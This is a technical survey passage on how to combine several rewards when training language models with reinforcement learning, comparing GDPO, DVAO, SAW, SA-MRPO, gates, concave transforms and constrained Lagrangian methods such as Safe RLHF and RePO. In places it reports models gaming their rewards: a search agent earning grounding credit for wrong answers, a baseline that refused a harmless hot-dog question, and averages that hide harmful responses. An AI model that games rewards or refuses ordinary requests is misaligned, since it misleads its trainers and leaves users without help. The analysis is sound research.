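Results also conflict on the batch normalisation that GDPO adds. Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. But in the mathematics tests of Jiang and colleagues, GDPO's average accuracy was 13.4% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 14.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one, far below the 25.8% and 33.3% of the untrained models. Nearly all of GDPO's answers were within the length limit. A version with separate normalisation but no batch step reached 38.8% and 45.4% accuracy.

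One possible reason is that the batch step enlarges the remaining differences. If nine in ten groups contain no differences and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.32, and dividing by it makes the remaining advantages about three times as large. A few unusual groups could then drive the whole update. But GDPO trained normally on tool calling in the same study, and the results come from one trained model per method, so bad luck or poor settings could also explain the failure.

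### Weights that change during training

Several methods from 2026 address these problems by adjusting the weights during training. They are all meant to shift influence away from rewards the model has already mastered, but they measure mastery differently.

DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization), from Jiang and colleagues, multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group and divides by the sum of the standard deviations. SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), from He and colleagues, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, both taken over the batch.

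Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average score directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the reward's average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls as s approaches 1. Suppose a response has a normalised score of +2 for format and −1 for correctness. With equal weights, training would reinforce it. If s is 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, any γ above 0.28 makes the total negative, so training discourages the response instead.

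These three rules agree on easy rewards but not on hard ones. The table shows the share of the total weight that an easy reward (earned by 99% of responses) and a hard reward (earned by 1%) each have after normalisation. Each is paired with a second reward that half of the responses earn, in a single large group with equal written weights.

| Method | 99% earn it | 1% earn it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 50% | 50% |
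| DVAO | 17% | 17% |
| SAW | 9% | 91% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 5% | 63% |

DVAO treats a rare success like a rare failure, because both have a small spread. SAW gives nearly all the weight to the hard reward, while SA-MRPO gives it less. DVAO and SAW also assume that a wide spread indicates useful information, which isn't always true. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, three rewards favoured the same actions on average, but the one with the largest spread was mostly noise. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the other two, even though they were more reliable.

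DVAO is closer to GRPO than its description suggests. It multiplies each normalised reward by that reward's standard deviation, which undoes the scaling, so the numerator is the weighted sum of the raw rewards minus its average, as in GRPO. Within a group, both methods therefore rank the answers in the same order and give each reward the same correlation with the advantage. They differ only in the divisor, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total and DVAO by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which is at least as large.

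The difference is greatest when the rewards are opposed. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, GRPO divides by 0.45 and DVAO by 2. GRPO therefore enlarges the small differences left after the rewards mostly cancel, while DVAO doesn't. Smaller updates on questions where the rewards disagree are a likely explanation for DVAO's good results. A fairer balance between rewards within a group can't be the explanation.

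The fourth method, AdaReward, asks the designer for a target score for each reward. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, developed it for a 14-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers by writing out a discussion between several judges. Its four rewards cover the final verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether the discussion was worth having, and the format, which the model mastered after about 50 steps. For a reward with weight w, AdaReward first calculates

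w × (1 + α × (target − average score))

The method uses a larger step size α (not the entropy coefficient) below the target than above it, so a weight rises faster than it falls. It keeps the result between fixed limits and moves the actual weight only part of the way towards that result. The other three methods calculate new weights from the latest scores alone, so their weights can change abruptly.

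The published gains vary in size and in how well the researchers checked them.

| Method | Reported gain | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| SAW | 0.2 points (1.5B) and 1.0 point (3B) in tool-calling accuracy over GDPO | Four evaluation runs |
| DVAO | 3.2 points (4B) and 1.2 points (8B) in mathematics over a plain weighted sum | One trained model per method |
| SA-MRPO | 3.8 points in mathematics over GDPO | One training run per method |
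| AdaReward | Better than fixed weights | – |

Repeating an evaluation measures how much a trained model's score varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. This matters most for SAW, whose gains are small. At 3 billion parameters, GDPO alone scored 35.6%, below GRPO's 36.3%, although Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order on a similar benchmark. But SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added 159% to 189%.

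Wang and colleagues provide a more informative comparison, with two or three training runs per method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for correctness and brevity and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across training runs, and average answer length.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
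| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

SA-MRPO's lead over GDPO is much larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over SAW is 2.5 points, not much more than the standard deviation of either method, so two or three runs are too few to show which is better. The methods rank differently in the mathematics tests run by DVAO's developers. DVAO was far ahead of GDPO in those tests but behind it here. GRPO did worst here, but a plain weighted sum beat GDPO by more than 25 points in those tests.

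Some of the extra accuracy may also come from allowing longer answers. SAW and SA-MRPO used about 75% more tokens than GDPO. Length can't explain all of the gain, since GRPO's answers were almost as long but much less accurate. Even with the best of these methods, shortening answers greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest problems. On AIME, the untrained model scored 50.0%, and no trained model exceeded 28.3%.

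Adaptive weights still need tuning. Wang and colleagues chose γ = 0.75 for this test as a compromise between correctness and length, and used 0.25 in another experiment. Their rule also assumes that a model can reach the maximum of every reward. If some problems are unsolvable, correctness keeps a high weight after the model has learned all it can.

A more serious risk is that a reward may still matter after the model has mastered it. The researchers point out that nothing in SA-MRPO requires the model to keep what it has learned, and on some coding benchmarks the method produced more programs with errors than GDPO did. Suppose 99% of responses pass a safety check and half are correct. SA-MRPO would give safety about 5% of the weight, although the designer might consider fixing the 1% of responses that fail more important than any gain in correctness. With AdaReward, the designer could set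 the safety target at 100%, so that the weight never falls. But the correction is proportional to the gap from the target, so a one-point gap would raise the weight very slowly.

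## Gates and diminishing returns in place of a plain sum

However carefully a designer sets the weights, a plain sum pays for each term whether or not the answer is any good. Verma ran into this problem with the search agent described earlier. An early version of its reward added five weighted terms:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer match those of the reference answer
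- a grounding reward for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

Only F1 depended on whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer copied from the results of one tidy search earned the grounding reward and avoided all three penalties.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other signs |
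|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Number of searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | 88% grounding, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the figures show it by step 1,000. By step 1,302 the training score had collapsed too, which suggests instability rather than a Goodhart failure. Verma also says the agent had learned to look busy, but it was making only about one search per question. The penalties would encourage this, because one search gives the agent something to quote, while a second loses points even if the question needs two facts.

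Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse, so Verma blames the structure of the reward and argues that new weights would only move the problem elsewhere. That claim is too strong, because a small enough weight on the auxiliary terms can give the most accurate policy the highest total reward. Some of the gap between the training score and the exact-match score may also be ordinary overfitting, since the two are measured on different questions.

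### Verma's gate

Verma's solution was to multiply the auxiliary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × auxiliary

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, and "auxiliary" is the weighted grounding reward minus the three weighted penalties. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, so a completely wrong answer gets no reward for being well grounded. The multiplier is 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

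The sigmoid has little effect, since it only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range. Unlike a strict yes-or-no rule, a smooth gate gives partly correct answers partial credit for good behaviour. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this is a weaker reason, since policy-gradient methods only use the reward's value and never differentiate it.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Verma trained four altered versions:

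- With F1 as the only reward, the agent made too many searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- With the plain sum instead of the gate, training survived but performance was worse and declined.
- Without Clip-Cov, the entropy control described earlier, training survived but accuracy fluctuated.
- A gate with a fixed weight did worst of the four, according to Verma, even though the F1-only run had collapsed.

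Training with the plain sum did not collapse in this test, which apparently had Clip-Cov switched on, so the earlier collapse may have been due as much to entropy as to the missing gate. Tests that removed one auxiliary term at a time are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started.

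These results come from one practitioner's work on one agent, and the measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of the gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% in the original run. That fall could still be real if the same evaluation produced both figures. Given Verma's estimate of how much training runs vary, detecting a 5-point difference between two designs takes about 16 runs of each.

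### A more controlled test

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter gate on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In this version of their mathematics reward, only a correct answer could earn the point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, the share of AIME answers over the limit, and average accuracy across all five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Length point for | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Average accuracy |
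|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO | Correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO | Correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate raised AIME accuracy with both algorithms, but only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model on that benchmark. With GRPO, losses of about one point on each of three other benchmarks cancelled the gain. The gate therefore worked best with GDPO's separate normalisation of each reward. The results don't include the spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

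The gate also reduced the early drop in correctness seen with the plain sum to a slight dip, followed by a recovery. One reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, rewards under the plain sum can differ only by length, so the model learns only to be brief. Under the gate, all of these answers earn zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

This also explains why more answers exceeded the limit, especially on the hardest benchmark. A wrong answer no longer earns any reward for being short. The extra length may explain some of the gain in accuracy, but not all of it, because GRPO with the gate produced more over-long answers than GDPO with the gate and was less accurate.

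Verma, by contrast, tried four times to normalise the search agent's terms separately, and none of the runs beat the gated sum. Verma argues that giving every term the same spread dilutes correctness, and that the agent's terms were too closely correlated to treat separately. But one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against a method that worked well with a gate in Liu and colleagues' test.

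### Correctness can still fall

Liu and colleagues write that a gate forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. The three answering styles show why this isn't guaranteed. If answers in a style are equally brief whether right or wrong, the average gated reward is

correctness × (1 + w × brevity)

With w = 1.5, the weight that made guessing the best policy under a plain sum, the careful style now earns 0.92, the brief style 1.14 and the guess 0.25. Guessing earns less than the brief style at any weight. But the brief style earns more than the careful one at any weight above about 0.71, and switching to it lowers correctness from 80% to 60%. The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, but the model can still earn more while being right less often if it collects the bonus more often when it is right.

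The gate also changes the effect of a given weight. With w = 0.5, the careful style earns 0.84 and the brief style 0.78, although the brief style ranked first under the designer's original objective, which rewarded brevity even in wrong answers. A designer who sees no value in a short wrong answer would prefer the gated ranking, but one who wants to reduce computing costs might not.

### Tasks the model never solves

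If a model never succeeds at a task, a gate removes every auxiliary reward that might have helped it start learning. Verma warns that the search agent's gate worked only because F1 gave partial credit often enough to open it. For harder tasks, Verma suggests using supervised training first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

Some terms should also stay outside the gate. For agents that use websites, Verma proposes three rules:

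- Penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and endless repetition always apply.
- Rewards for progress require a check that something has really changed, for example that a form contains the correct values and not merely that the agent clicked on it.
- Rewards for efficiency apply only after verified progress or success.

Liu and colleagues' programming experiment divides its rewards in a similar way. The 7-billion-parameter model received the length point only if its program passed every test, but it received a separate point for any program that ran without errors. Adding this ungated point reduced the share of programs with errors on all four benchmarks, with both GRPO and GDPO. On CodeContests, GDPO's share fell from 13.2% to 2.5%. However, GDPO's test pass rates fell by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. Leaving the term ungated is still sensible, because a program usually has to run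 before it can be correct.

### Errors in the correctness measure

A gate makes errors in the correctness score more harmful. Suppose the weight on brevity is 0.5 and a faulty checker accepts a short wrong answer. Under a plain sum, the error raises the answer's reward from 0.5 to 1.5. Under a gate, it raises the reward from 0 to 1.5, so the incentive to exploit the checker is 50% larger.

F1 can score an answer too high or too low. If the reference answer is one word and the model names two cities, one of them right, F1 is 0.67. The gate's multiplier is then 0.44, about 60% of its maximum, even though the model hasn't chosen between the cities. In a sample log entry from Verma, the agent correctly names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, but in a full sentence. F1 is only 0.31, so the agent receives about a quarter of the credit for its searching that it would have received for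 the one-word answer.

### Penalties behind a gate

Verma's gate multiplies penalties as well as rewards. When F1 is 0, an agent that makes fifty searches earns the same as one that makes one, so it has no reason to stop searching on questions it can't answer. The gate also applies to the penalty for malformed commands, which contradicts Verma's later advice to always apply such penalties.

A correct answer, however, receives nearly the full penalty. Its reward is 1 + 0.73 × auxiliary, which is negative if the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37. A correct answer then earns less than a completely wrong one. Even with a smaller net penalty, the agent can earn more by giving a less accurate answer. If the auxiliary total is −1.3, a half-correct answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.10 and a fully correct one earns 0.05.

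Whether this can happen depends on the weights and on how large the penalties can get. Keeping the total penalty below 1 point would prevent both reversals. Moving the penalties outside the gate would also penalise waste in wrong answers, but the designer would still need a limit, because otherwise a heavily penalised correct answer could earn less than a wrong one with no penalties.

### Paying less for what is already good

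A gate makes one term depend on another, whereas a concave transform changes a term independently of the others, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. The transform gives the reward the diminishing returns that Armstrong thinks are typical of human preferences.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their transform from the Inada conditions in economics. These describe a good, such as bread, that is extremely valuable to someone who has none and worth almost nothing extra to someone who has plenty. For a reward r and a threshold τ that marks a satisfactory score, the version they chose is

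f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

f(r) = β × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

The logarithm gives diminishing returns above the threshold, and a β greater than 1 steepens the penalty below it. Their best settings were τ = 0 and β = 2, applied only to the harmlessness reward. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged.

Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 0.5 for each. A plain sum gives both responses 1 point. With the transform, the first earns 3 − 4 = −1 and the second earns 0.5 + ln 1.5 = 0.91. Enough helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty for falling below the threshold. If the first response scored 5 for helpfulness, it would earn 1 point and beat the second despite being just as harmful as before.

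The researchers trained one version of Gemma 2B on the plain sum and another on the transformed reward. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then judged which version's responses were better. To test the two parts of the transform separately, they also trained versions that used only one part. The table shows how often the judge preferred each version to the one trained on the plain sum, excluding ties.

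| Transform of the harmlessness reward | Preferred as more harmless | Preferred as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 75% | 52% |
| Steeper penalty only | 65% | 60% |
| Diminishing returns only | 88% | 7% |

The 75% figure excludes ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so it makes the result look stronger than it was. Over all comparisons, the full transform won about 34% and lost about 11%. The baseline was also weak. When a user asked for hot-dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum offered none and added that it was not a doctor. The judge's preferences therefore show an improvement over a model that had learned to exploit its rewards, and may not hold against a better baseline.

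Most of the benefit came from the steeper penalty. Adding diminishing returns to it made responses somewhat more harmless but less helpful. The theory predicts that flattening the reward for harmlessness leaves more room for helpfulness, but diminishing returns alone made the model avoid answering questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't explain this, and a difference between training runs may be partly responsible. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that results from such a small model may not hold for larger ones.

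Applying a curve to each answer's score also does nothing useful for a reward that is always 0 or 1, because it can only change the distance between those two values, which is the same as changing the weight. To get diminishing returns on a success rate, the designer has to apply the curve to the average over many answers. For example, if the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the average rewards, the policy-gradient method suggested by Skalse and Abate weights each reward by 1 ÷ its average. A correctness rate of 50% then gets a weight of 2, and a format rate of 95% gets 1.05. SA-MRPO, described in the previous section, similarly shifts weight away from rewards the model has nearly mastered.

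### Scoring by the weakest term

A minimum rule takes diminishing returns to the extreme. The reward is the lowest of the separate scores, so raising any other score doesn't change it. In the example above, the response with scores of 3 and −2 would earn −2, and no amount of extra helpfulness could make up for the harm.

When each score is 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 only if an answer passes every test. A correct but long answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, whereas Liu and colleagues' gate still gives it the correctness point. Taking the minimum therefore makes successes rarer. If 10% of answers are correct and a fifth of those are short, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of containing at least one correct answer, but only a 28% chance of containing one that is both correct and short. In most groups, every answer would then score 0, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

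With graded scores, a minimum rule also requires a common scale, since a term with smaller values than the rest would nearly always be the lowest. Even then, the least reliable score may have too much influence. When several scores are close together, the one with the largest random errors is the most likely to be the lowest and set the reward.

A softer alternative is to give the weakest objective more weight without ignoring the rest. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes such a system for answering medical questions. The system uses fixed statistics to put the rewards on a common scale, then gives more weight to objectives on which the model is weak or that involve more risk, and less to rewards that largely repeat one another. Every reward still contributes to the total, so a response can gain from improving a score that isn't its lowest, but a high score on one objective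 can still offset a low score on another.

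## Setting limits in place of weights

A weight on brevity sets how much correctness can be traded for each point of brevity. Designers often know the level they need instead, such as how short answers should be on average. In a constrained problem, they can use those levels directly by maximising the task reward subject to each auxiliary measure reaching its stated level.

Suppose the designer of the question-answering model wants as many correct answers as possible with an average brevity of at least 0.35. The careful style fails, with a brevity of 0.1. The brief style exceeds the minimum but has a correctness of only 0.6. The best policy is careful half the time and brief half the time, which gives a brevity of exactly 0.35 and a correctness of 0.7. Mixing careful answers with guesses could also reach 0.35, but correctness would be only 0.61.

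Every constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which at the optimum is the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the constraint tightens. Here it is 0.4, the same weight at which careful and brief score equally in a weighted sum.

| Required brevity | Best policy | Correctness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Careful | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 50% careful, 50% brief | 0.70 | 0.4 |
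| 0.50 | 20% careful, 80% brief | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 75% brief, 25% guess | 0.48 | 1.25 |

With a constraint, the designer chooses the required level of brevity, and that level determines the exchange rate between brevity and correctness. A constraint can single out the mixtures in this table, which no fixed weight can do. Small changes to the constraint also have small effects. Raising the required brevity from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers correctness from 60% to 54%, whereas raising the weight on brevity from 1.2 to 1.3 cut it from 60% to 10%.

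The link between constraints and weights goes through the Lagrangian,

L = correctness + λ × (brevity − 0.35)

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is the best policy for a plain sum with weight λ. The maximum of L is never below the best correctness that the constraint allows. It is 0.80 at λ = 0 and 0.725 at both λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. Its lowest value, 0.70 at λ = 0.4, equals the best correctness under the constraint, a property called strong duality. But fixing λ at 0.4 and training as usual would not be enough, because policies tie at that weight and maximising L does not determine which mixture of them to use.

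### Why the multiplier oscillates

The standard algorithm learns the policy and the multiplier together. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and measure their average brevity.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + K × (0.35 − average brevity)), where K is a step size.
3. Update the policy to raise correctness + λ × brevity.

The automatically tuned temperature in soft actor-critic is a Lagrange multiplier for a constraint on entropy. EIPO uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep a novelty bonus from reducing the task reward the agent earns.

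Suppose each round's policy update finds the best policy for the current λ. With K = 0.12 and λ starting at 0, the model gives careful answers and λ rises by 0.03 per round. After 14 rounds λ is 0.42, and the model switches to brief answers. Brevity is now above the target, so λ falls to 0.39 and the model switches back, alternating from then on. The average over many rounds is the right mixture, but the policy in any one round is either too long-winded or briefer than it needs to be.

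Real training changes a policy gradually, which makes the swings slower and can make them wider. Suppose the model is always careful at first, λ starts at 0.4, K is 0.2, and each round changes the share of brief answers by λ − 0.4. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Rounds | Brevity, standard update | Brevity, with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
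| 10 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Under the standard update, λ keeps rising while brevity is below target. It therefore peaks at 0.56 just as brevity passes 0.35, when the pressure should be easing. By the time λ falls back to 0.4, nearly every answer is brief. If λ overshot past 1.25, the result would be worse, because the model would start learning to guess.

### Damping the swings

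Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard update is integral control, meaning that it responds only to the accumulated error, and a lag of a quarter of a cycle is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They added the two other terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

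λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current violation, I is the running total of past violations (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in the violation, or zero if it is shrinking. The proportional term reacts immediately and fades as the policy nears the target. The derivative term reacts to a growing violation, even before the policy crosses the limit. The integral term is needed because the other two vanish once the policy is exactly at its target, and the answering model needs a multiplier of 0.4 to stay there. The last column of the table uses K_P = 1 and no derivative term. Brevity overshoots once, to 0.40, and then settles.

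Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. With the standard update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training in all four environments they studied closely, across a wide range of integral step sizes. A large integral step size could also remove the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In one environment with a four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

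If every reward becomes ten times as large, the right multiplier does too, and the controller's settings no longer fit. They addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, which made training almost identical over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

The gains may not carry over to other tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID controller and a standard Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

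### Stopping each reward before it misleads

Two projects brought this approach to language models trained on human feedback. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to counter Goodhart failures in GPT-2, a small language model they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As their measure of true quality, they averaged several other automatic scores for the quality and variety of the text.

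When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other, and a level that is harmless for one reward alone may be too high when both are rising. They therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair as targets gave better results.

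They then compared five ways of training, with five runs each.

| Method | What it maximises | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence | Worse than the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each reward to its proxy point, with fixed weights | None | Worse than the best two |
| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence, and each reward at most its proxy point | Worse than the best two, unstable |
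| μ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward at least its proxy point | Second best |
| ξ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point | Best by a small margin |

The two best methods train the model to change as little as possible while reaching the required scores. The rewards are no longer the objective, so the model has no incentive to exceed those scores. ξ-PPO also allows negative multipliers, which push a reward back down when it overshoots. μ-PPO doesn't, and its intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain its slightly lower quality.

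The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since the researchers allowed ten preliminary runs to choose the weights for the unconstrained methods and ten to find the proxy points. The constrained method also held up better when training lasted three times as long, since weights tuned for one length of training may not suit another. But finding the proxy points requires measuring true quality repeatedly, and a designer who can do that could instead stop training when quality falls. Constraints improve on early stopping mainly when different rewards stop tracking true quality at different times.

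Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the proxy points within a single run. It performed well with much less computation, although the range of workable targets was small enough that the search may have started close to a good answer. They also note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training. Training can therefore produce the same alternation between careful and brief policies, which matters because designers normally deploy the final one.

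### Helpfulness subject to a safety limit

The second project, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers used the separate rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a positive cost means an answer is harmful. They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward, using a multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

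They compared this with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less sacrificed one objective for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier. A finer search might have narrowed the gap, because duality implies that some fixed weight also makes the constrained optimum optimal, even if other policies tie with it. The multiplier's practical benefit is that it replaces the search with a single run.

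After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. Each round included new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that take images as well as text.

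### Constraints under GRPO

GRPO's normalisation distorts multipliers just as it distorts fixed weights. If an algorithm adds the terms before normalising, changing one multiplier also changes the strength of every other term. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises each term separately before applying the multipliers.

Separate normalisation changes the exchange rate between terms, but this matters less here because the designer sets limits and the multipliers can adjust until the policy meets them. The altered update may still converge to a policy that meets the limits but is not the best such policy.

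The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a car, with a target of 99% compliance on three rules: causing no collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The benchmark's overall score for a scene falls to zero if the car breaks any of the benchmark's main rules, so using that score as the reward amounts to a strict gate.

| Training | Overall score | Stays on drivable area |
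|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.651 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 80.0% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 66.1% |
| GRPO, hand-chosen fixed weights | 0.623 | 76.5% |
| Constraints with PPO | 0.737 | 89.1% |
| Constraints with GRPO, normalising the sum | 0.743 | 88.7% |
| Constraints with GRPO, normalising each term | 0.774 | 92.8% |

The fixed-weight methods also normalise each term separately. Only the three constrained methods beat the supervised model. The strict gate probably left the model with too little to learn from. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, constrained PPO scored slightly higher than constrained GRPO (0.536 vs. 0.516).

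A second experiment, on school mathematics problems, reversed the usual roles by rewarding brevity and making correctness one of the constraints. Larger models had to meet a higher level of correctness.

| Model size | Required correctness | Constrained GRPO | Tokens | GDPO | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 293 | 62.9% | 297 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 350 | 77.0% | 330 |
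| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 257 | 76.8% | 127 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the constrained model was more accurate than GDPO's, and its answers were about the same length. At 7 billion, it was 12 points more accurate but used twice as many tokens, so neither method is plainly better. Constrained PPO did about as well at that size, with 89.1% correctness and 328 tokens. The results do not include the variation between training runs.

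All the constrained models met their correctness targets on the training problems but missed them by 4 to 10 points on the test problems. A constraint controls behaviour only on the data that the algorithm uses to check it. A designer who needs 90% correctness in use should measure correctness on held-out questions and set the training target above 90%.

### Levels that are wrong or out of reach

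A designer can misjudge a required level as easily as a weight. If the true objective is still correctness + 0.5 × brevity, the best required brevity is 0.6, which scores 0.90. Requiring 0.35 scores 0.875, and requiring 0.70 scores 0.825. These errors do less damage than a weight of 1.5, which led to guessing and a score of 0.60, but requiring a brevity of 1.0 would also lead to guessing. Moskovitz and colleagues found that moving their targets 10% up or down reduced quality.

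A limit is easiest to choose when it has a plain meaning, such as the share of answers that break a rule, which is why Girgis and colleagues score each constraint as 0 or 1. The output of a learned cost model has no natural unit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets a limit of 1.495 on such a cost because that value gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. A designer who picks a limit this way is tuning a trade-off by trial and error, as they would with a weight.

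A designer can also set a level that is impossible to reach. No mixture of the three styles is correct more than 80% of the time, so if the designer demands 90%, the constraint is always violated and the multiplier on correctness rises without limit. The model becomes careful all the time, and brevity stops mattering. Two levels that are achievable separately can also be impossible to reach together, such as a correctness of 0.75 and a brevity of 0.35. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others, and suggest tightening the levels gradually during training. To avoid this problem, they chose lower correctness targets for their smaller models, which required a rough idea of what each model could achieve.

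### What an average hides

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting loophole "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

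Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. The very safe response now counts as 0 rather than −10, so the average is 2.5 and the violation is visible. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, as judged by the same cost model.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
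| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost of Llama's responses far below zero, but almost a quarter of them were still harmful. RePO did better on every measure, though the cost model used to judge the responses had also supplied the training signal. When GPT-4 judged responses to a different selection of prompts, it rated only 72.0% of those from the RePO version of Alpaca as safe, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF. RePO still ranked higher, but a constraint on a learned cost limits harm only to the extent that the cost model measures it accurately.

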